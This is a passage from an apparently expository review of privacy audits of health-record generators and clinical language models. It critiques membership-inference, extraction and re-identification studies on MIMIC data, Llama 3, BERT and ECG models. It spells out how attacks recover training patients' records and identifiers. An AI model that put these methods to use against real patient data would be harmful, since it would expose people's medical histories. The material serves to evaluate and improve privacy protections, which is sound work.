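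CEHR-GPT's threshold is lax for patients with short records and strict for those with long ones. A different sex adds 2 to the distance, a different race adds 2 and each differing code adds 1. A synthetic patient of the same age, sex and race can therefore differ by up to four codes and still count as a match. For a patient with three codes, even an empty record is close enough. A patient with 30 codes is labelled a member only if some synthetic record shares nearly all of them. Only 7% of records fell below the threshold. An accuracy near 50% implies that about half the people in the test were members, so an attacker who was right about all of that 7% would still have scored only 57%. The test was therefore unlikely to find a leak among patients with long records, who are the easiest to identify.

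HALO's test has a milder version of this problem, because it ignores synthetic visits after the target's last one. A patient with one routine visit therefore counts as close to every synthetic patient whose history starts with a similar visit.

RawMed's test is sensitive to the position of events. It turns each patient into a grid with one row per event, keeps only the last 243 events for MIMIC-IV (114 for eICU) and compares the grids cell by cell. If the generator copied a patient but left out one event, every row on one side of the gap would shift by one place and no longer match. Stibbe and colleagues add that the test would count a wrong digit in a measurement as much as a different medical concept.

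PromptEHR tests for membership inference by training a classifier to tell synthetic records from held-out ones, then using it to tell training records from held-out ones. Like the classifier in *LOGAN*, it may learn to spot flaws in the synthetic records, which doesn't help it recognise training records.

The PromptEHR records themselves may also be flawed. Jiang and colleagues report that PromptEHR's original code adds half of a real patient's diagnosis codes to each synthetic record, so that diseases appear about as often as they should. If the developers ran their membership test on records made this way from training patients, the AUROC of 0.505 is evidence that the attack was weak.

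Stibbe and colleagues conclude that developers should also test generators patient by patient, as researchers do with language models. They tried this by attaching random labels to each patient's record.

### One test for five generators

Jiang and colleagues removed some of these differences in June 2026 by rebuilding five generators and attacking them all in the same way. They trained medGAN, CorGAN (another GAN), PromptEHR, HALO and a small version of the language model GPT-2 on diagnosis codes from MIMIC-III. They also rewrote PromptEHR so that the model generates every code itself. The attack measures the distance from each person to the nearest synthetic record and labels the closer half as members. Half the people really were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

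| Generator | People classified correctly |
|---|---|
| medGAN | 49.3% |
| HALO | 51.4% |
| PromptEHR | 52.2% |
| CorGAN | 52.7% |
| GPT-2 | 52.9% |

They describe these scores as close to random guessing and conclude that none of the models memorised much, which is fair for an average patient. But GPT-2's score varied by only 0.4 points when they resampled the data, so its 2.9-point lead over guessing is probably real, though small.

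In the same paper, the developers repeated the attack using only the most common diagnosis codes, then added progressively rarer ones. As they went from the most common 90% of codes to the most common 99%, the attack became more effective against nearly every generator. They conclude that rare codes can help to identify people and that the resulting risks need mitigation, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion from the main test.

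Earlier studies often avoided rare codes by keeping only the first three digits of each diagnosis code, which reduced 6,955 codes to 1,071 categories. Diabetes with kidney complications (250.40) and diabetes without complications (250.00) then both become 250. Shortening the codes makes the data easier to model but removes much of what distinguishes one patient from another, so a reassuring result on shortened codes may not hold for full ones.

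The generators also produced few rare codes. In 10,000 synthetic patients, HALO produced 55% of the codes found in the real data and CorGAN only 21%. If a generator never outputs the code for Gaucher disease, nobody can use that code to find the patient who has it. Some of the apparent privacy therefore comes from the generators' failure to reproduce rare diseases, and a generator that reproduced them could be less private.

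The benchmark does not include EHRDiff, a diffusion model for health records, or EHR-Safe, which its developers designed with privacy in mind, so it provides no independent check on either.

### Attacks on synthetic intensive-care stays

In February 2026, Zhumagambetov and colleagues published the broadest audit of generators for hospital time series. They used the first 48 hours of intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV and excluded stays that were shorter or had missing series, which left 46,337 stays by 35,794 patients. They split the data by patient, so nobody's stays appeared in both the training and held-out groups. Excluding short stays also removed anyone who died or left intensive care within two days, so the audit doesn't measure how exposed those patients would be.

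They tested four generators: GHOSTS (a GAN the same group had developed), HALO, KoVAE (a variational autoencoder) and Diffusion-TS (a diffusion model). They trained each one on sets of 25 to 21,057 stays, using its developers' default settings, and then attacked the 20,000 synthetic stays it produced.

Some of the attacks used only the synthetic stays. These included the Monte Carlo count of nearby records, the density of synthetic records around the target, and several versions of the distance to the nearest synthetic record, one of which allowed for shifts in timing. The others also used reference data. They were calibrated GAN-Leaks, *LOGAN*'s classifier and two versions of DOMIAS, one with a simple density model and one with a neural network. Because each stay had 2,592 measurements, most attacks worked on 40 combinations of them.

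The Monte Carlo attack gives a typical picture. These are its AUROCs:

| Training stays | Diffusion-TS | KoVAE | GHOSTS | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 250 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 21,057 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With up to 100 training stays, an attacker could pick out every stay used to train Diffusion-TS. With 250, the attack barely worked, and with 500 it failed. The other generators leaked much less when trained on few stays, and the scores for 25 stays have an uncertainty of about 0.08, so the lower scores may be partly due to chance. Zhumagambetov and colleagues report that no attack did better than guessing for any generator with more than 500 training stays. This was also true of attacks that used only the patients' sex, age,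 race, marital status and length of stay, which GHOSTS and HALO also generate.

Some attack AUROCs differed slightly from 0.5 with larger training sets. With 8,000 training stays, the attack based on synthetic density scored 0.52 against HALO, with an uncertainty below 0.01. But it also scored 0.51 against two of the other three generators, so the training stays may have been slightly more typical than the held-out ones. An AUROC of 0.52 would be of little use to an attacker unless a few patients accounted for most of the excess over 0.5.

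The abrupt change for Diffusion-TS fits Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments on faces, in which copying started later in training when the training set was larger. The threshold therefore also depends on how long a hospital trains its model. Zhumagambetov and colleagues used default settings throughout, so a hospital that trained for longer might need more than 500 stays to avoid copying.

The team generated 20,000 synthetic stays at every training size, so the attacker had 800 for each training stay at the smallest size but fewer than one at the largest. Zamanlooy and colleagues found that publishing more synthetic records helped attackers who didn't have the model. The audit doesn't show what would happen if a hospital trained on 21,057 stays and released 200,000 synthetic ones.

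### Reference data from other hospitals

Some attacks need reference data, which an attacker may not be able to get from the hospital that trained the generator. Zhumagambetov and colleagues therefore repeated these attacks with 8,348 stays from eICU, which come from other US hospitals. The eICU stays worked about as well as held-out stays from MIMIC-IV. Diffusion-TS and KoVAE, for example, were highly vulnerable to both DOMIAS and calibrated GAN-Leaks with either source.

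Keeping its remaining records private therefore doesn't protect a hospital from an attacker who can download records from elsewhere. The team chose eICU partly because its hospitals follow similar protocols and use similar software, so the result may not carry over to reference data from a children's hospital or another country. The attacks failed with both sources when the training sets were large.

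### Which attacks could have detected a leak

The most useful part of the audit is a check on the attacks themselves. In place of the synthetic stays, Zhumagambetov and colleagues gave the attacker the real training stays. This is the worst leak possible, and any working attack should spot it. Several did not:

| Attack | Uses reference data | AUROC with 500 training stays | AUROC with 21,057 |
|---|---|---|---|
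| Monte Carlo count | No | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Distance to nearest synthetic record | No | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Synthetic density | No | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| DOMIAS, simple density model | Yes | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| DOMIAS, neural density model | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Calibrated GAN-Leaks | Yes | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| *LOGAN* classifier | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The neural version of DOMIAS failed at every size. Zhumagambetov and colleagues suspect its network could not estimate the density of this kind of data. They say they could not reproduce its developers' results on MIMIC-IV, even with the developers' own code. The LOGAN classifier worked to some extent on up to 100 stays but did no better than guessing on 250 or more.

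Calibrated GAN-Leaks got steadily worse as the training set grew, apparently because of how the attack calculates its score. This version subtracts the distance to the nearest real reference record, so the attacker doesn't need a second generator. It then converts the difference to a score between 0 and 1, with more negative differences scoring higher. A difference of −5 gives 0.993, and a difference of −40 gives a score so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. Distances between stays with thousands of measurements can be that large.

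When the "synthetic" data are really the training data, every member is at distance 0 from its own copy, so nearly all members score 1. A held-out stay also scores 1 if its nearest training stay is clearly closer than its nearest reference stay. With n training stays and m reference stays, the nearest one is a training stay with probability n/(n + m). These held-out stays tie with the members, and a tie counts as half in the AUROC:

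AUROC = 1 − ½ × n/(n + m)

If the attacker had 1,000 reference stays, this formula gives almost exactly the published scores:

| Training stays | Formula | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 21,057 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

If this explanation is right, the attack's performance would drift towards 0.5 with a large training set even if a hospital published its patients' actual records. Its failure against generators trained on thousands of stays is therefore no evidence that they are safe. Ranking people by the unconverted difference would avoid the ties.

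Ties also explain why, for Diffusion-TS with 100 training stays, calibrated GAN-Leaks had an AUROC of 0.85 but classified only 50% of stays correctly. The attack labels a stay as training data if it scores above the median. It labelled none that way, which can happen only if at least half the stays share the top score. Someone who looked only at the accuracy would have missed a serious leak.

The remaining attacks are the Monte Carlo, distance and density attacks and the simple version of DOMIAS. Their failure against generators trained on thousands of stays is evidence that the generators did not copy their training sets outright, since the attacks would have detected that. It is less clear whether they would detect partial copying. In a second check, the team gave the attacker only 80% of the training stays, and the two density-based attacks, synthetic density and DOMIAS, did much worse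 than the rest. On the patient attributes, those two were weak even with all of the training data. At 21,057 stays they scored 0.50 and 0.60 respectively, probably because so many patients share the same age, sex and race.

### Does the audit support its title?

The paper's title describes generators of clinical time series as privacy preserving if trained on "moderate amounts of patient data". The abstract makes the narrower claim that established attacks are ineffective when the training set is large enough. The discussion goes further, saying that such data can be regarded as anonymous under reasonable conditions and that 500 samples is a moderate requirement.

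Zhumagambetov and colleagues audited only the models' output. They left out white-box attacks and attacks that use the probabilities a next-event model assigns to a record, although HALO's developers had included one of the latter in their own tests. The results therefore don't apply to a hospital that shares the model or lets outsiders query it.

The audit did not test the strongest attacks available to someone who sees only synthetic data. None of its attacks trained comparison models with and without the target, or used shadow models to learn to recognise members of the training set. Attacks using shadow models won the MIDST competition. Yao and colleagues' comparison models exposed about a fifth of a training set of 1,000 people, while the intensive-care attacks failed on a training set half that size. Yao and colleagues used different generators and much simpler data, so the same attack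 might do worse on intensive-care stays, but the audit doesn't show whether it would.

Attribute inference is also missing. Zhumagambetov and colleagues argue that an attacker has to know that the target was in the training data before inferring anything about them, so a generator that resists membership inference is safe from both. But an attacker may know that from another source. For example, a man whose former wife took part in a trial would already know that her record trained the trial's generator, and could use the synthetic data to guess her test results.

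The team also acknowledge that they trained on one dataset and that the threshold might be higher for more complex data. Attacks can show only a minimum level of risk, and the team expect the safety margin to shrink as attacks improve.

The audit does support the narrower claim that simple attacks based on distance or density will do no better than guessing on average if a hospital trains one of these generators on several thousand stays with default settings and publishes only about as many synthetic stays as real ones. This rules out the wholesale copying that Diffusion-TS showed with 100 stays, but it is not enough to call the data anonymous. The figure of 500 should not be treated as a general minimum, because it comes from one database and one set of training choices.

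### Clinical tables

Two other studies from 2026 tested generators on clinical tables with one row per person. In both, membership attacks performed about as well as guessing, but a distance measure raised concerns.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings*, trained a variational autoencoder and CTGAN, a GAN for tables, on 20 variables from 5,831 people in rural Korea, only 48 of whom had had a stroke. The membership attack had an AUROC of about 0.500, but it was indirect. The attacker trains a disease classifier on the synthetic data and checks whether the classifier is more confident about members than about other people. This attack could detect a patient only if some trace of their record remained after training both the generator and the classifier.

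Kim and colleagues also directly measured the distance between real and synthetic records. They conclude that exposure varied among the most exposed people, and that a single overall score would have missed this variation. The variational autoencoder's records showed less of this exposure than CTGAN's.

Masud and Hasan worked on a different problem, that of generators producing impossible patients. In one test, 45.2% of the records CTGAN generated for a stroke dataset broke at least one rule, such as that nobody under 18 is married. Their solution, best-of-N, generates several candidates for each synthetic patient and keeps the one that breaks the fewest rules. With 16 candidates per patient, none of the 500 records they generated from CTGAN broke a rule in any of three datasets.

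Choosing records in this way might also favour those closest to real patients, since real patients mostly obey the rules. Masud and Hasan therefore ran a membership attack, which had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.51 for CTGAN with 16 candidates. They also calculated the share of synthetic records that lie closer to a training record than 99% of randomly sampled baseline records do. The share was 22.6% for the stroke data and 100% for a cardiovascular dataset of 68,599 people. They warn that the membership attack alone may substantially underestimate the risk.

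The 100% is less alarming than it sounds, because the baseline seems to have come from a different and much worse generator. On the cardiovascular data, that generator's records were on average 25.9 away from the nearest real patient, compared with 3.6 for CTGAN without selection and 3.2 with it. If the cut-off had been based on CTGAN's unselected records, the selected records could not all have fallen below it. The other generator's records were so unrealistic that a classifier trained on them did no better than guessing on real patients, so nearly any realistic record would count as unusually close by comparison. Selection moved CTGAN's records only slightly nearer to real patients, partly by removing impossible ones.

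The membership result is no more informative. Masud and Hasan trained on 70% of the cardiovascular data, or about 48,000 people, but generated only 500 synthetic records for each method. Even if all 500 had been exact copies of different training patients, a distance-based attack would recognise only those 500, about 1% of the members, and would have to guess about everyone else. Its AUROC would be about 0.505, only 0.005 above chance, while the published scores have an uncertainty of about 0.018, so the test could not have distinguished a dataset made entirely of copied records from one with no copies.

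Masud and Hasan had also set aside about 10,000 people as a test set, but neither measure of closeness used it. Comparing the synthetic records with those people's records too would have shown whether the model had copied its training records or had only produced realistic ones.

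## Can a health-record model be prompted into revealing a patient?

The audits of synthetic records tested what a generator produces without a prompt. A next-event model can also continue a patient's history when given the beginning, so an attacker who knows part of a record can try to extract the rest.

Tonekaboni and colleagues and Stibbe and colleagues both borrow their definition of successful extraction from research on language models. A training record is split in two, and the second part is extractable if the model, prompted with the first part and always choosing the most probable next code, reproduces the second part exactly. The patient in the earlier example had a history of diabetes, metformin, Gaucher disease and depression, in that order. His depression is extractable if a model given the first three codes ranks depression as the most probable next code.

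By the same definition, metformin is extractable from the records of thousands of people with diabetes, but a model never trained on those records would also predict it correctly. As with attribute inference, only extra accuracy on training patients counts as a leak, so the test needs held-out patients for comparison.

### Six tests on one model

Tonekaboni and colleagues built six tests and ran them on EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV to predict the next event in a patient's record. They chose it because it can both generate records and turn a record into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the patient for use in other software.

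The first test measured how closely the model could continue a real patient's history. For about 3,000 training patients, the researchers prompted the model with increasing amounts of the record, from nothing up to the first 50 codes. They sampled hundreds of continuations and measured the distance from each one to the patient's real next 100 codes. Longer prompts gave closer continuations, but results varied a lot between patients, and for some the model did no better than with no prompt. The model also produced rare codes less often than they occur in the real data.

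The second test looks for three kinds of stigmatised diagnosis: infectious diseases such as HIV and hepatitis C, substance abuse, and mental illness. It removes any code directly related to the diagnosis from the prompt, then flags the patient if the diagnosis appears in more than 30% of the continuations.

| Diagnosis group | Patients who have it | AUROC, age alone | AUROC, 50 codes | Patients flagged, 50 codes | Flagged correctly |
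|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 0.548 | 0.742 | 56 | 23 |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0.622 | 0.751 | 281 | 162 |
| Mental illness | 6.0% | 0.604 | 0.724 | 280 | 202 |

(The paper labels the last column a count of positive predictions, but its precision figures fit only if these are the correct ones. For infectious disease, 23 out of 56 gives the published 0.411.)

When prompted with only a patient's age, the model flagged nobody. When it was given 50 codes from the patient's record, most of the patients it flagged for substance abuse or mental illness did have the diagnosis. This is worrying if the model memorised their records rather than predicting the diagnosis from the prompt. Tonekaboni and colleagues accept that many correct predictions reflect ordinary medical inference. For example, they considered it reasonable that the model predicted HIV for one flagged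 patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell.

They were more concerned about a 48-year-old who went to the emergency department with a history of falls and left shortly afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, although the prompt did not mention alcohol. They counted this as a failure of the test and a possible case of memorisation. However, alcohol is a fairly common reason for a 48-year-old to keep falling, and a model could learn that from other patients. A simple check would be to count how many held-out patients of about that age with similar visits have an alcohol diagnosis. If about 31% do, the model could have made this prediction without memorising the patient's record. The paper reports no such comparison for this patient or for the table above.

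### Does changing the age separate memory from medicine?

Tonekaboni and colleagues address this problem with a perturbation test. They take a prompt that produced a sensitive diagnosis, change a personal detail and leave the rest alone. If the diagnosis disappears, they conclude that the model had memorised one patient's data. EHRMamba2 uses no demographic information except age, so they changed the age.

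They show results for one patient with hepatitis C and one with alcohol abuse. In both cases the prediction held steady at nearby ages, which they interpret as a general pattern. The prediction of alcohol abuse became less likely at older ages.

That decline shows why changing the patient's age is a poor test of memorisation. Alcohol diagnoses become less common in old age, so a model that had memorised no one should also predict fewer of them. Only the shape of the curve is informative. A gradual fall between 50 and 80 is expected, but ordinary medicine could hardly explain a prediction of 31% at age 48 and 8% at both 47 and 49.

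A prediction that stays the same when the prompt changes doesn't rule out memorisation either. If an unusual sequence of ten codes is enough to trigger a patient's memorised record, the model may keep reproducing that record whatever age the prompt gives. Tonekaboni and colleagues confirmed that the test can work, using a toy model that they had programmed to produce a rare digit whenever a sequence began with 0 and then 1. Changing the first digit cut the share of outputs with the rare digit from 100% to about 2.5%. But they had made the rare digit depend on the digit they changed, and nobody knows which part of a real prompt triggers a memorised record.

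One could also make the same age changes for patients who were not in the training data and see whether the predictions for training patients are more sensitive.

### Rare diagnoses, embeddings and membership

Another test concerns patients with a diagnosis or procedure code that appears only once in the training data. Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted the model with the patient's age and that code, then looked for sensitive diagnoses in the output. They were worried by two cases. In one, the code was for dependence on sedatives and the model predicted substance abuse. In the other, the code was for a mild manic episode and the model predicted mental illness. Both codes already belong to the predicted groups, so the prompts contained the answer, and Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that the codes strongly indicate the diagnoses. They also repeated the sensitive-diagnosis test on patients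 aged 85 and over, who are easier to identify because there are few of them, and the model flagged none.

The other two tests came out near chance. In the probing test, a classifier was trained to predict sensitive diagnoses from the model's embeddings of the first 10, 20 or 50 codes. Its AUROC ranged from 0.500 to 0.566, and half of the 36 published scores are exactly 0.500, the score of a classifier that gives every patient the same answer. The model's own continuations predicted the same diagnoses from 50 codes with AUROCs above 0.72. The model could therefore be used to infer more about these patients than the classifier extracted from the embeddings, so the failed probe is weak evidence that the embeddings are safe to share.

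The membership test scored 10,000 records from the training and test sets by the average log-probability of each record's least probable codes. Training records scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. This score penalises rare diseases even more heavily than the uncalibrated likelihood does, because it uses only the least probable codes.

### What the attacker already has

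Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that a leak matters less the more an attacker must already know to cause it. In Ouyang's article *MIT scientists, including an IMES faculty member, investigate memorization risk*, team member Marzyeh Ghassemi says there is very little risk of harm if the attacker needs the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests. She asks why someone with that much of the record would "need to attack a large foundation model for more".

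This is a good reason not to panic about results that need 50 codes, but it is less convincing when an attacker holds one part of a record and wants another. In MIMIC-IV, as Stibbe and colleagues encode it, the median record is about 340 codes long, so 50 codes might cover one hospital visit. An employer who obtained the paperwork from that visit would not have a psychiatric diagnosis made three years later. Partial records also get out fairly often. Ouyang reports that the US health department recorded 747 breaches in 24 months, each affecting more than 500 people.

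### Random labels

Stibbe and colleagues distinguish memorisation from medical prediction by adding to each record a label, called a canary, that can't be predicted from medical knowledge. Before training, they assign each patient A or B at random, with equal numbers of each, and append the label to the patient's record. A model that hasn't memorised a patient's label can predict it no better than chance.

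To test a patient, they give the trained model the whole record up to the label and read off its logits (raw scores, before the model turns them into probabilities) for A and B. The probability that the model gives to the correct label, considering only these two options, is

π = 1 / (1 + e^−(logit of the correct label − logit of the other label))

and the memorisation score is 2π − 1. It is 1 if the model is certain of the correct label, 0 if it has no preference and −1 if it is certain of the wrong one. If the correct label is A and the logits are 3 for A and −1 for B, the difference is 4, π is 0.98 and the score is 0.96. If the correct label had been B, the same logits would have scored −0.96.

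They first checked that the score detects heavy memorisation. They deliberately overfitted a model with 49.5 million parameters, meant for about 230,000 patients, to just 1,000. Those patients' records contained about 1.2 million codes, so the model had about 42 parameters per code. The average score was 0.969 for the training patients and −0.002 for 28,560 held-out patients. The model's predictions for held-out patients were often confident too, but they were wrong as often as they were right.

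The overfitted model also reproduced parts of its training records. Stibbe and colleagues gave it varying amounts of a patient's history up to the 400th code and had it generate the next 100 codes. With enough context, it got nearly all of them right for training patients. For held-out patients, accuracy stayed much lower and improved only slightly with more context. This is extractable memorisation as defined above, and the clearest case of it in coded health records. But no hospital would train a model this way, and Stibbe and colleagues say they did not test realistic training.

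### The same test on 228,508 patients

A companion paper from November 2026 does test it. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained the same kind of model on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients, once with the random labels and once without. There were now about six codes for every parameter. They tested the models early in training, at the point where the error on held-out patients was lowest, and at the end of a four-day run. AUROC here measures how well the model's preference between A and B predicts a patient's actual label:

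| Model | Mean score, training patients | AUROC, training patients | AUROC, held-out patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted to 1,000 patients | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 228,508 patients, early | 0.002 | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| 228,508 patients, lowest held-out error | 0.008 | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| 228,508 patients, end of training | 0.008 | 0.548 | 0.498 |

An AUROC of 0.549 is only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance, but with this many patients the difference is far too large to be chance, and general medical patterns can't explain it. The model had retained a little information about its training patients. It had already done so when the held-out error reached its lowest point, so stopping training there, as developers usually do, would not have prevented it.

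The model had memorised its training labels too weakly to help an attacker target any one patient. At the point of lowest held-out error, it gave the correct label a probability above 55% for 30,529 training patients and did the same for the wrong label for 22,311. Above 75%, there was one patient in each group, so an attacker relying on the model's most confident labels would have got one right and one wrong.

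The model may remember other details better than it remembers the labels. Each label appears once, at the end of the record, while a chronic disease can appear at every admission. In Dombrowski and Kainz's chest X-ray experiments, models never reproduced a mark that appeared on a single image, but sometimes reproduced marks that appeared on 20.

Stibbe and colleagues therefore also tested real clinical codes on the model trained without labels, this time comparing training patients with held-out ones throughout. They repeated the reconstruction test with 3,000 of each. Longer prompts improved accuracy by similar amounts in both groups, so most of the improvement Tonekaboni and colleagues saw with longer prompts was probably also prediction rather than memorisation, although the two models differ. With 320 to 400 codes of context, accuracy was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher for training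 patients. Over 3,000 patients and 100 codes each, that is about 2,000 extra correct codes. These might be spread thinly over all the training patients or come from a few dozen whose records the model has largely memorised. The average doesn't show which, but the canary scores suggest the thin spread, at least for the labels.

The last experiment tried to extract diagnoses of depression. For each of 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with depression, it used as a prompt the shortest beginning of the record that no other patient in the training data shared and that did not mention depression. The model then generated 20 continuations of up to 1,000 codes. A short prompt identifies the patient but gives the model few clinical hints, so a high rate of correct answers for training patients would point to memorisation.

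When the model's held-out error was lowest, depression appeared in 16.4% of its continuations for training patients who had the condition and 16.8% for held-out patients who had it. For similar patients without depression, the figures were 11.0% and 12.0%. The model was therefore only slightly more likely to predict depression for patients who had it, and being in the training data made no detectable difference.

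The experiment could have missed a leak in two ways. First, about a third of the patients received the diagnosis only after the 1,000th code of their record, often beyond the point where the model had to stop generating. Second, with 300 patients in each group, the uncertainty on the difference was about two percentage points either way. If the model had memorised three of the 300 and generated their depression diagnosis every time, the average would have risen by only 0.8 points, which is within that uncertainty.

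### Models trained on clinical notes

Doctors' notes contain information that medical codes don't, including names. Early evidence on models trained on notes was reassuring. *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) trained BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on notes from MIMIC-III. The notes had no names, so the researchers inserted invented ones. They then gave the model sentences of the form "Mr. [name] is a patient with [blank]" and used its answers to rank possible conditions for each of 27,906 patients.

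The model's ranking of conditions for each patient had an AUROC of 0.614, which is better than chance. Listing conditions from most to least common, in the same order for every patient, scored 0.926, so an attacker would have guessed better without the model. The model scored only 0.616 even when Lehman and colleagues inserted the patient's name into every sentence of the notes. They warned that stronger attacks might succeed, and their attempt to have the model generate text gave mixed results.

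Larger models that write text are a different matter. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned language models (trained existing ones further) to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health with the names and dates left in. They then gave the models the start of each training record and checked whether the output matched the real text for at least 30 tokens in a row. (A token is a word or part of one.) These are the results for Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters:

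| Tokens in the prompt | Records copied, before fine-tuning | Records copied, after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 3.89% |
| 200 | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 300 | 4.17% | 23.82% |
| 500 | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The model reproduced some text before it had seen the hospital's records, presumably because notes are full of stock phrases. Fine-tuning would also teach it this hospital's own phrases, which it could then reproduce for patients it had never seen. Li and colleagues did not report the same test on held-out patients, so the table doesn't show how much of the increase comes from memorising individual patients' records.

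In 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned Llama 3 reproduced 3,192 identifiers that matched the patient's real record: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names probably belong to staff, since the paper's example is a doctor's signature on a report. The check, as the paper describes it, would also count an age repeated from the prompt. But a model can't infer a name or a street from medical knowledge, so these matches are harder to explain without memorisation. When Li and colleagues read 200 of the outputs that overlapped with real notes, they found 98 sensitive details that fall outside the legal definition of an identifier, such as a history of drug use, and 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed. Removing identifiers automatically before training would therefore leave some behind.

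In a second model, copying also began before the usual warning sign, a rise in error on held-out records. Copying had increased substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while the held-out error kept falling until the seventh.

### Was this patient's note in the training data?

Membership inference also works on notes, even after names are removed. In *De-identification is not enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on 8,066 de-identified hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III to assign diagnosis codes, then attacked it. The attack used the classifier's confidence in each code and had an AUROC of 0.79. This was a worst-case test, because the attacker learned to recognise members from the same classifier, using records whose membership was already known.

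They then replaced the real summaries with synthetic ones, which GPT-3.5 wrote around key phrases that software had extracted from each real summary. A classifier trained on the synthetic summaries assigned codes nearly as well. The attack on it was also nearly as good at finding the original patients, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74 compared with 0.75 for the same number of real summaries. Cutting the number of phrases from 1,000 to 250 made little difference.

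Each synthetic summary was GPT-3.5's rewrite of one real patient's summary, so the patient's details passed from the prompt into the output without the model having to memorise them. A hospital that makes synthetic notes this way gets much less protection than the word "synthetic" suggests.

The best-known attacks did little better than guessing on a language model fine-tuned on health records. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, audited Llemr, which answers questions about patients in MIMIC-IV. They scored 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 held-out pairs by the probability the model assigned to the answers. The AUROC was 0.539, and at a 1% false-positive rate the attack identified 1.46% of the training pairs, where guessing would identify 1%. Rewording the questions and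 answers, as an attacker without the exact text would have to, gave almost the same result (0.540 and 1.59%).

These simple attacks used no comparison models and had no access to the model's parameters, and stronger ones can do much better. On a set of healthcare texts, *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports that the plain loss attack caught 4.2% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, while a newer attack caught 17.2%. These figures come from a different model and don't carry over to Llemr, but they show how much a weak attack can miss.

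Nemecek and colleagues also scored each question separately, although an attacker usually wants to know about a person. In *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021) measured leakage as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Leakage was at most 7 percentage points when they scored single passages from clinical notes, and GPT-2, which generates text, leaked more than BERT. The attack was stronger when they averaged the model's error over everything written about a patient. The gain could be large for a model like Llemr. If 25 questions about one patient each gave independent evidence as weak as an AUROC of 0.54, averaging them would raise the AUROC to about 0.69. Questions about the same patient overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but scoring questions separately doesn't show by how much.

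## What is known about models that generate ECGs?

A hospital can remove the names from a clinical note, but the shape of an ECG itself identifies the patient. The position of the heart and the path of the electrical signal through it vary from person to person, so each person's trace is distinctive. If a generator copies a patient's trace, anyone with another ECG of that patient might recognise it.

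### Finding a person from one heartbeat

Macierzanka, Sau and colleagues (2025), in *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data*, measured how well patients can be re-identified from their ECGs. They used 864,283 ECGs from 72,455 patients at the Boston hospital that also supplied MIMIC-IV. They reduced each ten-second recording to a single typical beat, then trained a Siamese neural network, which runs several inputs through identical copies of one network, to turn each beat into a list of 128 numbers. Training moved lists from the same person closer together and lists from different people further apart.

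The team then simulated an intruder who has one ECG of a known person and wants to find that person in an anonymised dataset. Each dataset contained exactly one ECG from that person, and the network succeeded if it picked that ECG as the closest match. They tested only patients whose ECGs had not been used in training.

| ECGs in the dataset | Picking at random | Network, ECG only | Network, with sex and age to the decade |
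|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 79.2% | 91.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 62.6% | 78.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 45.0% | 60.6% |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | 40.0% | 54.7% |

The intruder can also tell which matches to trust, because a true match tends to be much closer than the next-closest candidate. In datasets of 1,000, the gap was wide enough to trust the match for 29% of the people, and the network matched 98.7% of them correctly.

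Illness made people harder to recognise. In datasets of 1,000, the network found 72.5% of people with normal ECGs but only 44.6% of those with left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that changes the shape of the beat. Even when successive outpatient ECGs were taken at least a year apart, the network correctly judged 95.7% of the pairs to be from the same person.

All the data came from one hospital, so the network might do worse elsewhere. The person being sought was also always in the dataset. An intruder who didn't know whether the person was there would have a harder task, because some ECG is always the closest match, even when the person is absent, and the team set their threshold for trusting a match on datasets that contained the person. Even so, Macierzanka and colleagues' conclusion that ECGs should count as identifiable data, especially in small research datasets, seems right.

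This makes ECG generators easier to attack. Most attacks on coded records assume that the attacker has the target's record. With a copied ECG, a different recording of the same patient could be enough, such as one from an insurance medical. The network's input was only one averaged beat per recording, so a generator could expose a patient by reproducing the shape of their heartbeat, even if the rhythm was new.

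### How SSSD-ECG uses diagnoses

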